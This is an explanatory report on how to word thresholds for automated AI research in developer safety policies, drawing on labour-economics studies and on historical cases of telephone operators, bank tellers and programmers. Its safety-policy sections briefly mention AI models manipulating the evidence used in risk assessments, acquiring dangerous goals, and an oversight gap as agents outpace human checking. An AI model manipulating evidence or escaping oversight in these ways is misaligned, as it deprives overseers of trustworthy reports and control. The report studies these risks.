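# Defining automated AI research while the researcher's job is changing

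## What a threshold for automated AI research is for, and three ways to write one

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work of building new AI systems and improving existing ones. Automating it means having AI systems do some or all of that work. A threshold, or trigger, for automated AI R&D is a stated condition that, once met, obliges a developer or regulator to act, for example by tightening security or holding back the next model until safeguards are ready. Several AI companies have included such thresholds in their safety policies.

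The wording of the condition has practical consequences. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, judged that its newest released model did not meet the company's own threshold. The next day it stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. Research also changes as AI takes over parts of it, so a condition that names the work of one year may describe hardly anyone's work a few years later.

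### What AI researchers do

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more from the same data in a different order. The team designs a comparison, writes the code, runs it on many chips while watching for crashes, and works out whether the difference is real and what to try next. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of this work as choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results.

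Most frontier AI companies divide this work between research scientists and research engineers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists typical duties for each. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments running, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and build datasets. The two jobs overlap a good deal. Both depend on people who raise money, hire staff and obtain hardware, but most discussions of automated research leave those people out.

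Definitions differ even on what counts as AI research. Toner and colleagues count only work that improves what AI systems can do, while Chan and colleagues also include research on safety and security. An AI system that sped up safety research alone would count only under the second definition.

This report uses "task" to mean a unit of work with its own result, such as writing the code for an experiment, and "role" to mean a position a person holds, such as entry-level researcher. The tasks in a role can change while the job title stays the same.

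### What crossing a threshold sets off

Thresholds of this kind belong to a wider family of promises called if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024): if an AI model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay deployment or further development if they are not ready. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes company policies of this sort as conditional red lines. Karnofsky's follow-up paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), proposes six capabilities for the "if" half, including the ability to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

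Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a detailed example of the "then" half. Its main recommendation is that any developer at this threshold make a strong argument that the risk is under control. Safety engineers call such a structured argument, with its supporting evidence, a safety case. The developer should be able to argue that even users backed by a leading state would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The argument must also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and the possibility that the model has acquired dangerous goals. AI systems might by then be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, so Anthropic advises assessors to consider that the models may have manipulated the evidence.

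Anthropic also promises a full external review whenever one of its risk reports covers models past the threshold and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the risk themselves.

A pause is the least certain of the consequences. Anthropic presents the safety argument as a recommendation for the whole industry and does not promise to meet it regardless of what competitors do. It reasons that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. It commits to delaying development only in narrower circumstances, for instance when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Its unconditional commitments are more modest. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the February 2026 version commits the company, at this threshold, to pursue the relevant goals on its public safety roadmap, including ambitious security research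 and complete logs of all critical development work.

### Why developers want a trigger here

The worry begins with a feedback loop in which more capable models supply more research labour, the extra labour raises the total research effort, and the greater effort yields more capable models (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). Whether the loop accelerates depends on how much each turn adds to the next, even with computing power held constant. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by the evaluation organisation METR, cites economic models in which automation produces in months the progress that would take many years at the current rate.

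Toner and colleagues warn that people would see and understand less of the research as AI did more of it, and that faster progress would leave researchers, executives and governments less time to notice a problem and act on it. Competition would push companies to automate anyway. Much of this could happen out of public view, because companies often use new models internally before they release them.

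Chan and colleagues treat the problem as an "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen the gap because AI agents produce more code and experiments for people to check, while the remaining staff lose the close knowledge of the systems needed to spot errors. But automation can also narrow it. Agents leave extensive logs, companies can monitor them continuously in ways that human staff would not accept, and researchers who no longer write code could spend that time checking the agents' work. A high degree of automation is therefore a reason to check whether oversight is adequate and to have safeguards ready, but it does not by itself prove that oversight has failed.

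Experts disagree about how far the loop will go. Some at the workshop expected each round of automation to make the next one faster, while others expected progress to stall or to move only as fast as the steps that AI cannot do. In another possible outcome, which Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie" model, progress keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution, so people remain central however much AI takes over. Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence can settle the matter in advance, because each camp can readily explain results that seem to contradict its view. That is a good argument for a conditional promise because, as the Carnegie Endowment primer notes, people who think a capability is imminent and people who think it may never arrive can agree on what should happen if it does.

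### What a usable trigger needs

Most of Karnofsky's criteria for a good tripwire concern whether a capability should have one. The capability should connect to a plausible threat and be one that might arrive fairly soon, the damage should be very large, and the safeguards should be hard to put in place. The remaining criterion, that the description should help people design tests, is the only one about wording. The wording of a trigger for automated research needs to do more than guide the design of tests.

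The threshold has to trigger early, because security against a hostile state takes a long time to prepare. One remedy is a buffer, which requires the safeguards once tests suggest that the capability is near. Anthropic's original 2023 policy specified a sixfold margin, but the company dropped the figure a year later, saying that the science of evaluation could not support a precise one. Waiting for full automation would be too late. METR (2026), in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could do everything. The choice of evidence also affects how early the threshold triggers. Toner and colleagues class tests of AI capabilities as leading indicators, because capability comes before adoption, and records of what happens inside companies as trailing ones. Hiring patterns could be especially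 slow to reveal a change, because a company might sideline its researchers well before it stopped employing them.

The condition must also be measurable. Karnofsky warned that vague thresholds do little harm while models fail even easy tests, but leave much room for interpretation once models pass them. He proposed pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. Staff surveys are easier to run but provide weaker evidence. METR found that Anthropic's survey of its own employees provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse, and that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Better access to company data helps only up to a point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive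 private data, but much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible readings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded only that it was plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

A threshold is hard to protect from gaming when the same company writes it, runs the tests and announces the result. A developer facing expensive safeguards has a motive to find that its models fall short, and one seeking investment may prefer to advertise how much its AI can do. Testers can make a model look weaker than it is by prompting it badly or withholding tools, and a model can look stronger than it is by reproducing answers from its training data. Chan and colleagues recommend tracking several measures together, because no single one follows automation closely and the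 weaknesses of one can offset those of another. Reviewers with no financial stake in the outcome provide a further check, and they can also watch for changes to the threshold itself. Anthropic revised its threshold in both April and July 2026. It gave its reasons each time, and described the July target as one that "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Finally, the condition has to keep its meaning as the work changes. Chan and colleagues expect that people may move towards verifying that AI systems have designed and run experiments correctly, which people did not do before automation. If the condition covers only the old tasks, AI may satisfy it while people remain indispensable for the new ones. But AI may never satisfy a condition that covers whatever people currently do, because people keep moving to new tasks that AI cannot yet do.

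### Three families of definition

Under a fixed-task definition, research is automated when AI can do a stated share of the tasks on a list frozen at a given date. An example is "Research is automated when AI can do tasks that took up half of our researchers' time in January 2025."

A fixed-role definition counts research as automated when AI can replace the person in a named role. One example is "Research is automated when AI can do the whole job of one of our researchers." This definition also needs to give a date for the job, because the job today may have little in common with the job in January 2025.

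An output-based definition is about results, regardless of who does what, such as "Research is automated when AI has doubled the number of projects our researchers finish in a year." Any such definition needs a baseline to compare the present with, which can be a past period or an estimate of how the present would look without AI. The AP (2026) used a past period when it reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before.

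### One invented team

A hypothetical research team spends 50% of its time coding, 20% monitoring runs, 20% designing experiments and 10% writing up. AI agents then take over the coding and monitoring. The team stays the same size and now spends 40% of its time directing and checking the agents, 40% designing experiments and 20% writing up. Each project used to take 100 hours of human work, and still needs as much design and writing as before.

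| Task | Share of time before | Share of time now | Hours per project before | Hours per project now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50% | 0% | 50 | 0 |
| Monitoring runs | 20% | 0% | 20 | 0 |
| Directing and checking agents | 0% | 40% | 0 | 20 |
| Designing experiments | 20% | 40% | 20 | 20 |
| Writing up | 10% | 20% | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100 | 50 |

A project now takes 50 hours of people's time, so the team finishes twice as many as before. Without the new task of directing and checking, a project would take 30 hours and the team would finish more than three times as many as before.

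The team is well past the threshold under the fixed-task sentence, because AI does work that used to fill 70% of the team's time and the threshold is half.

Automation has not begun if the fixed-role sentence refers to the job as it is today, because AI does none of the things the researchers now do. If the sentence refers to the job as it was in January 2025, AI comes much closer but still does not meet the threshold, because it cannot design the experiments or write them up.

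The team is exactly at the output-based threshold, but a small change in the assumptions would change that. If design and writing each took 10% more time per project, perhaps because the easy ideas had run out, the team would produce only about 1.8 times its old output with the same division of the working week. The doubling also assumes that the team has enough computing power to run twice as many experiments.

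Output can mean several things. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the useful output of a researcher's time, and for this team it is two. The research speed-up is the factor by which AI multiplies the pace of a whole research effort, which also depends on computing power. The rate of AI progress is how fast models improve from all causes, so it also depends on the size of training runs. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In that model, researcher uplift equals the square of the speed-up in finding better algorithms. If every team in a company had the invented team's uplift of two, the company would find better algorithms only about 1.4 times as fast, and it would still be some way from a threshold that required AI to double the rate of AI progress.

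## How the content of jobs changes when tasks are automated

The hypothetical research team handed its coding and monitoring to AI agents and took on the new task of directing and checking them. Office and factory workers went through similar changes when computers arrived, and labour economists have studied those changes for more than twenty years. Most of their data predate modern AI, so the data show how a job tends to change when machines take over part of it, but are less useful for predicting how fast AI will cause such changes.

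### The task model

By the 1990s economists knew that industries with more computers employed more graduates, but not why. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) treated a job as a series of tasks and asked which of them a computer could perform. They called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, as in monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. A task was nonroutine if people could do it but could not state the rules well enough to program them. Their examples included driving through city traffic and reading the scrawl on a personal cheque. Machines can now do both, so which tasks count as nonroutine depends on the date.

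The simplest version of the model has one equation for output, Q:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

L_R is the routine work that people do, C is the routine work that computers do, and L_N is nonroutine work. β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much nonroutine work matters. Adding L_R to C treats a computer as a perfect replacement for a person at routine tasks. Multiplying by L_N makes routine and nonroutine work each more valuable when there is more of the other.

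If computers get cheaper, pay for routine work falls in step, because employers will not pay a person more for it than a computer would cost. Firms buy more computers and get more routine work done, which makes an hour of nonroutine work more valuable. For example, a thorough search of the literature improves a lawyer's research. Some people who did routine tasks then move to nonroutine ones, so people do less routine work even though the total amount goes up.

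The set of tasks in this model never grows. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo added new tasks to it in work published from 2018 onwards. In their version, automation has a displacement effect: workers lose a task and the share of income that went with it. Higher productivity offsets some of the loss, because cheaper production raises demand for the tasks that people still do. The reinstatement effect also brings work back, through new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines. The theory does not guarantee that the gains will match the losses. Autor and Thompson (2025) point out in *Expertise* that the net effect on wages is ambiguous even when the set of tasks is fixed.

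Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies a task model to research itself. The pace of progress depends on the share of research tasks that machines can do, how much more a dollar buys from a machine than from a person at those tasks, and how badly slow tasks hold up the rest. Call the share γ and the machines' cost advantage k. For one possible strength of bottleneck (θ = −1 in Jones's notation), the model gives

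research speed-up = 1 / [γ/√k + (1 − γ)]²

compared with a laboratory that has the same budget and no machines. If machines do half the tasks and are 100 times as cost-effective as people, research goes about 3.3 times as fast. At 10,000 times it goes about 3.9 times as fast, and no further improvement at that half of the tasks could take it past four. With the 100-fold advantage, about 91% of the laboratory's money would still go on people, although they do only half the tasks. Jones keeps the list of tasks fixed, so the calculation leaves out new tasks such as checking the machines' work, which would probably lower the speed-up.

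### Change within occupations

Computers can change a country's work in two ways. Workers may leave occupations full of routine tasks for other occupations, or the tasks inside an occupation may change while its name stays the same. Only change inside the occupation makes a job description out of date. Economists separate the two with a calculation called a shift-share decomposition. For any feature of work A, such as the proportion of people who work in teams,

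ΔA = Σ W_o ΔA_o + Σ A_o ΔW_o + Σ ΔA_o ΔW_o

where W_o is the share of workers in occupation o at the start, A_o is the starting level of the feature in that occupation, and Δ means the change over the period. The first sum holds the size of each occupation constant, so it captures change within occupations. The second captures moves between occupations, and the third is a remainder.

*Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* (Freeman, Ganguli and Handel, 2020) separates changes within occupations from moves between them. It uses O*NET, a US government database that draws on questionnaires in which workers describe their own jobs, and compares 2005 with 2015 across 371 occupations that cover about 60% of employment. The share of workers who gave teamwork one of the two highest ratings rose by 5.6 percentage points. Changes within occupations added 5.3 points, moves between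 occupations added 0.7, and the remainder subtracted 0.4. Changes within occupations were the larger component for 222 of the 244 questions studied.

Most of the changes were modest, though. The proportion of workers who rated their job as highly automated fell from 17.4% to 14.3%, and the proportion who spent much of their time on repetitive motions rose slightly. Change within occupations dominated partly because the relative sizes of occupations barely changed in those ten years. The count of 222 therefore shows where the change took place but gives little indication of its size.

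Larger changes show up over longer periods. *The Evolution of Work in the United States* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2019) counts words associated with different kinds of task in about 7.8 million job advertisements from the *Boston Globe*, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Between 1950 and 2000, words for routine mental work fell from 2.0 to 0.9 per thousand, while words for nonroutine analysis rose from 2.9 to 5.5. The paper estimates that 88% of the overall change in tasks happened within job titles. However, employers may describe a job differently even when the job itself hasn't changed. To allow for changing vocabulary, the researchers used a statistical model that groups words appearing in similar contexts. Their main result also held with other word lists, and with broader occupational categories instead of job titles.

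To see whether computers had caused this kind of change, Autor and colleagues compared the 1977 and 1991 editions of the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, in which US government examiners rated the demands of each occupation. Occupations where computer use grew fastest had shifted furthest from routine mental tasks towards analysis and dealing with people. The economists found no such link for routine manual tasks. They give the example of secretaries, whose entry in a government careers handbook mentioned typing, shorthand and dealing with callers in 1976. By 2000 the entry included training new staff, doing research on the internet and taking on duties that had once belonged to managers.

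How much these changes mattered is less certain. The economists estimated that task changes inside occupations accounted for almost 40% of what computers added to the demand for graduates between 1980 and 1998. That estimate used the task changes they predicted from growing computer use. When they used the changes that examiners had recorded instead, shifts in different tasks cancelled out, and the changes inside occupations added nothing to the demand for graduates. The records were also incomplete, because examiners re-evaluated occupations that covered only 73% of employment. The economists assumed that the other occupations had not changed.

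Surveys of West German employees give a more direct record, because they asked people which tasks they performed. *IT Capital, Job Content and Educational Attainment* (Spitz 2003) used four rounds, from 1979, 1984/85, 1991/92 and 1998/99. *Technical change, job tasks, and rising educational demands* (Spitz-Oener 2006), a later article by the same economist, found that occupations had come to require more complex skills, especially where computers spread fastest. It attributed about 36% of the rise in workers' education to changes within occupations. Spitz's earlier working paper, *Are Skill Requirements in the Workplace Rising?*, had put the share at around 50%, so the direction of the change is more certain than the size of its effect. Neither figure is comparable with the 88% from the job advertisements, which is a share of the change in tasks.

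Changes in job content can also reverse. *The Nature of Technological Change 1960-2016* reports that the use of abstract skills within US occupations rose in the first half of the period and fell in the second.

### New tasks and new job titles

Job titles give only a rough idea of how much work is new, because a new title can describe old work and a job can take on new tasks without changing its title. David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller used eight decades of census job titles to estimate that about 60% of Americans working in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarises their more recent research, which found that 18% of US workers in 2011–2023 held jobs introduced since 1970. New work also paid more, which the economists attribute to the scarcity of people with the expertise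 to do it.

Autor and Thompson looked for new tasks directly by comparing official descriptions of 303 US occupations from 1977 and 2018. They converted each task description into a set of numbers that represents its meaning, so that two wordings of the same task would have similar numbers. A task from 1977 with no close match in 2018 counted as removed, and a task from 2018 with no close match in 1977 counted as added. They decided how close a match had to be after checking 600 proposed matches by hand. About 66% of the removed tasks were routine, while 77% of the added ones were abstract, meaning they involved problem-solving and complex communication. Occupations that gained more tasks also gained more new job titles, which suggests that both methods detect real change.

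Routine tasks fell from 50% of listed tasks in 1977 to 32% in 2018. When Autor and Thompson weighted each occupation by its employment, the share fell only from 42% to 36%, so the list changed much more than the average employee's work. A fixed-task definition of automated AI research could likewise give different results depending on whether it counts the listed tasks or the people who do them.

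Whether a task counts as removed also depends on how it is worded. For file clerks, operating a keypunch machine to enter data on cards counted as a removed task, and inputting data into computer systems counted as an added one. If the task had been described in 1977 simply as "entering data", it would have counted as still present in 2018.

### Losing the easy tasks or the hard ones

Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and stock and inventory clerks, but the two occupations then moved in opposite directions. The figures below come from Autor and Thompson, and pay is adjusted for inflation.

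| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson argue that computers took over accounting clerks' easier tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and left the problem-solving that requires training. Fewer people were qualified for the remaining work, so pay rose and employment fell. Inventory clerks instead lost their more expert tasks and kept work that almost anyone can do, such as counting and stocking. More people could enter the occupation, and pay fell.

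The argument assumes that each worker has to do all the remaining tasks in the job. If employers could hand the difficult parts to a specialist, automating the easy parts would not raise the standard for everyone. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because higher productivity satisfied the demand for their work.

The same pattern appeared across the 303 occupations. Autor and Thompson measured expertise by the rarity of the words in a task description, reasoning that specialists use words that other people seldom need. A one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's expertise went with a rise of about 18% in pay, and an increase of a tenth of a standard deviation went with a fall of about 5% in employment relative to other occupations. Occupations that gained tasks, by contrast, tended to grow. Word rarity is a crude measure,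 and some executive jobs score too low because their descriptions consist of vague phrases such as "improve efficiency". Four occupations that shrank sharply, including telephone operators, also fitted the theory badly, because it assumes that every occupation keeps some tasks that machines cannot do.

In the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) tried a similar exercise for AI, using Claude conversations from November 2025. It removed the tasks people were using Claude for from each occupation and looked at what was left. Travel agents would lose complex planning and keep ticket purchases and payment collection. Property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations. Across the economy, the remaining work would be less skilled on average.

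No one has observed these jobs changing in this way. In 52% of the conversations on Claude's consumer service, people were learning, getting feedback or working through a task with the model, so they often used Claude for a task without handing it over entirely. The exercise also leaves out any new tasks the jobs might gain. It does show that the percentage of tasks automated is not enough to describe a job, because two jobs can each lose half their tasks and one can become easier to fill while the other becomes harder.

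### Why one estimate was 47% and another 9%

The best-known estimate of how many jobs computers could take over treats each occupation as a unit. For *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University worked with machine-learning researchers to judge whether each of 70 occupations could be automated. They trained a statistical model on those judgements and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. About 47% of US employment was in occupations with an estimated probability above 70%.

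Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated about 9% for the United States. They used an international survey in which individual workers reported what they did, so two people in the same occupation could face different risks. In a 2017 paper, they found that accounting for differences in tasks within occupations alone lowered the estimate for US jobs from 38% to 9%. Most of the gap between 47% and 9% therefore comes from whether risk is estimated for whole occupations or for individual workers' jobs.

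Suppose an occupation has ten workers, and machines could do 60% of the work of six of them and 90% of the work of the other four. The average is 72%. If a job counts as "at high risk" when machines could do more than 70% of it, an estimate based on the occupation's average puts all ten jobs at high risk, while one based on individuals puts four at high risk. Using the average can also understate the number of high-risk jobs. An occupation with an average of 65% would contribute none, even if machines could do nearly everything that some of its workers do.

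The lower figure better describes the variety of people's work, but Arntz and her colleagues built on Frey and Osborne's scores, so both figures rely on judgements from 2013 about what computers could do. Both are estimates of what is technically possible, not forecasts of job losses. Freeman and colleagues give a reason to be careful with such forecasts. In their data, how automated an occupation was in 2005 explained less than 1% of the variation in how its employment share changed over the next ten years.

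A fixed-role definition raises the same difficulty. "AI can replace an entry-level researcher" could mean replacing a composite of everyone with that title, most of them, or each of them. If their work varies as much as other workers' does, AI could replace the composite well before it could replace most of the individuals.

### How quickly a job description goes out of date

A job description that was never updated could be badly wrong after forty years, as the secretaries and file clerks show, but it was usually still usable after ten. Few of the broad features that Freeman and colleagues highlighted changed by more than about five percentage points between 2005 and 2015, although such averages can hide the loss of particular tasks.

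Freeman and colleagues cite a count of the kinds of software used in each occupation, which rose by 26% in three years, from an average of 12.5 in 2015 to 15.8 in 2018. Changes within occupations made up 90% of that increase. The words for nonroutine analysis in Atalay and colleagues' job advertisements increased more slowly, becoming only about 1.3% more frequent each year. A description that names particular programs will probably need revising much sooner than one that names the purpose of the work.

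Official job descriptions have not kept up with changes in the work. Each annual release of O*NET adds new information from workers for roughly a hundred occupations and carries over older ratings for about eight hundred others. At that rate, updating every occupation takes around nine years, so a threshold that takes its task list from such a database may already be out of date when someone adopts it.

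Autor and Thompson found that the expertise required in clerical jobs rose nearly four times as fast as the average between 1980 and 2018, while in most sales jobs it hardly changed. The American and German studies both found faster change where computers spread faster. Technical jobs also change quickly. David Deming and Kadeem Noray, who tracked skill requirements in online job advertisements from 2007 to 2019, found that graduates in subjects such as computer science and engineering start with a large earnings advantage that soon shrinks. They attribute this to employers asking for new skills, which makes the ones these graduates learned obsolete.

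These changes happened over decades, as computers spread. Anthropic notes that economically important technologies have historically taken about half a century to spread fully across the United States, and estimates that use of Claude could even out between the states in two to five years. This estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates from only three months of data. But AI research is technical work that relies heavily on computers, and the people who do it are among the first to use new AI tools, so a list of their tasks will probably go out of date faster than the historical averages suggest.

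## Trying the three definitions on telephone operators, bank tellers, programmers and radiologists

Studies of hundreds of occupations show how work tends to change, but not when a particular threshold would have been met. One way to find out is to imagine that someone had written the threshold for an occupation before machines changed it. Telephone operators, bank tellers, programmers and radiologists make good test cases because people predicted at the time how much of their work machines would take over.

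Suppose the writer adapted the three sentences about the hypothetical research team to these four jobs. The fixed-task threshold is met when machines can do the tasks that filled half the working time, the fixed-role threshold when they can replace the person who held the job at the date of writing, and the output-based threshold when they have doubled what each worker produces. Nobody wrote such thresholds at the time, so the dates below are reconstructions. A threshold counts as useful here if it would have been met early enough for people to prepare for a real change in who did the work or how fast it got done.

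### Telephone operators

In 1920 about one in fifty working American women was a telephone operator, connecting calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied what happened when AT&T, then the largest employer in the United States, brought in dial telephones, which let callers make their own connections through mechanical switches.

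When machines could first do the core task depends on what "could" means. Inventors had a working mechanical switch by the early 1890s, or by the 1880s according to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021), an earlier paper by the same economists. AT&T began experimenting with the equipment in 1902 but kept its operators because the machines cost more and performed worse. Its engineers first recommended mechanical switching for large cities in 1917. Dial service grew from 32% of telephones in AT&T's Bell system in 1930 to 60% in 1940.

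A fixed-task threshold could therefore have been met in the 1890s if the machine only had to work, in 1917 if it had to be worth buying, or in the 1930s if it had to serve most customers. A warning in 1917 would have been the most useful, because the 1890s were decades too early and many of the jobs had already gone by the 1930s.

When a city switched to dial, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working there as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. This would not have met a fixed-role threshold, because people still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. That harder work went to better-trained operators, who tended to be older. The Bell system did not finish converting its telephones to dial until 1978. A company that waited until machines could do the whole job would have acted long after most local operators had left.

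An output-based threshold would probably have triggered in each city on the day of the switch. If a city made as many calls as before with 50% to 80% fewer operators, each remaining operator served two to five times as many. This estimate is rough because the count covers only young women, and older operators were more likely to stay. A threshold based on overall productivity might not have triggered, since Feigenbaum and Gross found that mechanical switching had little effect on it. Callers now did the dialling themselves, and AT&T had to pay for the machines and for technicians to maintain them.

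### Bank tellers

*ATMs Didn't Reduce Tellers But Today's Tech Will*, by the software company MX, cites a 1973 *New York Times* prediction that cash machines would replace up to 75% of tellers. The machines did reduce the number of tellers needed in the average urban branch, from 21 to 13. But this made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, helped by looser regulation. The number of urban branches rose by more than 40% between 1988 and 2004.

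The total number of tellers did not fall. Bessen (2015), in *Tellers, toil and technology*, argued that technology of this kind moves workers to new jobs instead of replacing them entirely. The essayist David Oks writes that the story has become "something of a minor parable of the economics profession". But the branch figures only partly explain why the total did not fall. A 38% cut in staff per branch and a 40% rise in branches would leave about 13% fewer tellers in urban branches, so growth elsewhere presumably made up the difference.

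Teller numbers did fall later. *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, cites a 15% drop between 2022 and 2023. It attributes recent branch closures largely to digital banking, such as depositing cheques by phone. Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, but phones gave customers fewer reasons to visit them.

If handling cash filled at least half of a teller's day, a fixed-task threshold would have triggered in the 1970s, decades before the jobs disappeared. A fixed-role threshold would not have triggered, because cash machines never did everything a teller did in 1973. The output-based threshold would not have triggered by 2004, because the number of tellers a branch needed had fallen by a factor of 1.6, and the threshold was a factor of two.

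All three thresholds concern the work inside a bank branch, so none would have shown in advance that customers might stop needing the branch. Similarly, if a new training method made some kind of experiment unnecessary, AI researchers would lose that task even though AI had never learned to do it.

### Programmers

Programming is the closest precedent for AI research because it is technical work on computers and programmers built the tools that automated parts of it.

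"Computer" was once a job title. After the First World War, the US Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground had soldiers and local people with good grades in arithmetic calculate firing tables for artillery. According to *The Myth of the Coder*, a history of early programming work, these human computers followed printed sheets that set out each step of a method mathematicians had devised. They looked up values in tables, added, subtracted and copied down the results. A task list from that period would have been almost entirely arithmetic, which electronic machines could do by the late 1940s. People still planned the mathematics, and they also began writing instructions for the machines.

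In an influential early guide to programming, Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann separated planning a program from coding it. The planner drew a flow diagram, and coding meant turning each box into machine instructions. Later histories often describe the coder as a low-status technician whose job disappeared when compilers arrived, which translate a language convenient for people into machine instructions.

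Hardly anyone seems to have held the separate job of coder, turning flow diagrams into machine instructions. At a 1954 summer conference at MIT, only eight of more than 50 participants said their groups distinguished coders from programmers. A US Department of Labor survey in 1959 listed 13 occupations in electronic data processing, and none of them matched that description. *The Myth of the Coder* attributes the idea of a separate coder largely to Grace Hopper, who ran the automatic programming department at the computer maker UNIVAC. Hopper presented coding as the first human job the computer would take over. Three articles by Hopper and colleagues contain 60% of the mentions of human coders that the history counts in trade magazines between 1954 and 1960.

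A fixed-role threshold for the coder would have been met as soon as compilers worked well, but it would have described a job that few people had. Hopper had a reason to define the role by what compilers could do, because that definition made them more appealing. An AI company setting a threshold for replacing an "entry-level researcher" could similarly define the role as mostly tasks that its models do well, or mostly tasks that they do badly.

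The phrase "automatic programming" also changed meaning. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, recalls a paper from the 1940s in which Saul Gorn argued that automatic programming was feasible. Programmers then punched holes in paper tape by hand. With Gorn's system, a programmer would write a short code such as CLA and the computer would punch the right holes. Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, writes that by 1954 many people used the phrase for tools that let them refer to memory locations by name or that fetched ready-made routines from a library. These systems slowed the machine by a factor of five or ten, and programmers had become convinced that efficient programming could not be automated.

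John Backus led the IBM team that proved them wrong with Fortran, a language in which scientists could write something close to ordinary algebra. IBM's preliminary report (1954) breaks down the cost of solving a problem by computer into tasks. Less than 25 cents of each dollar went on analysis and programming, and more than 25 cents went on staff to code and debug the program. Machine time for debugging took about 25 cents, as did running the finished program. Coding and debugging usually took more than three-quarters of the total time. IBM predicted that Fortran would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging".

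The result of a fixed-task threshold would have depended on whether the share was measured in steps or in time. *Digital Computers Advanced Coding Techniques* (1954), a set of course notes, divides the same work into eight steps and classes coding, typing and debugging as routine enough to mechanise. Mechanising all three would cover less than half of the steps, but by IBM's estimate, coding and debugging alone took well over half of the time.

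The prediction was right about coding. IBM released Fortran in April 1957, and *Automatic Programming* (Backus, 1958) reported that a year later it was producing more than half of the machine instructions at about 60 computer centres. Programmers still had to debug. At General Motors, repeated testing and recompiling typically made programs of more than 300 to 400 statements too expensive until the next version of Fortran let programmers split them into parts, according to the *Transcript of Question and Answer Section* from a session on the language's history. IBM had given a single figure for coding and debugging together, so we cannot tell whether coding alone had taken up half of the time. A task list needs to give each task's share of the time separately, because machines may take over only some of the tasks.

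Output rose sharply, but by how much depends on the measure:

| What people measured | Improvement with Fortran |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time for programming | Often 10 times shorter |
| Programming and coding effort at General Motors | 5 to 10 times less |
| Cost of each debugged machine instruction at a contract programming firm | About 4 times lower |
| Cost of a typical programming job at General Motors, including computer time | 2.5 times lower |

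All four measures would have met a threshold of doubling, but the cost of the whole job would not have met a threshold of tripling. The firm's figure and the one for elapsed time come from Backus, who had an interest in Fortran's success. The General Motors figures come from George Ryckman, who used Fortran there. His estimates of effort leave out the time spent formulating and analysing the problem, which Fortran did not do.

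Programmers still had plenty of work. Ryckman estimated that the company's computing workload grew at least three times as fast as it would have with the older methods. More people also learned to program, because Fortran took less training. *Letting the Computer Boys Take Over* (2003) recounts that by the end of the 1960s programmers were at the centre of what the industry called a "software crisis", and employers struggled to find experienced ones.

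The fixed-task threshold would therefore have been a poor forecast of employment but a well-timed warning that computing was about to speed up. Developers want thresholds for AI research mainly because they worry about the pace of progress, so a task-based threshold could serve its purpose even if every researcher kept a job.

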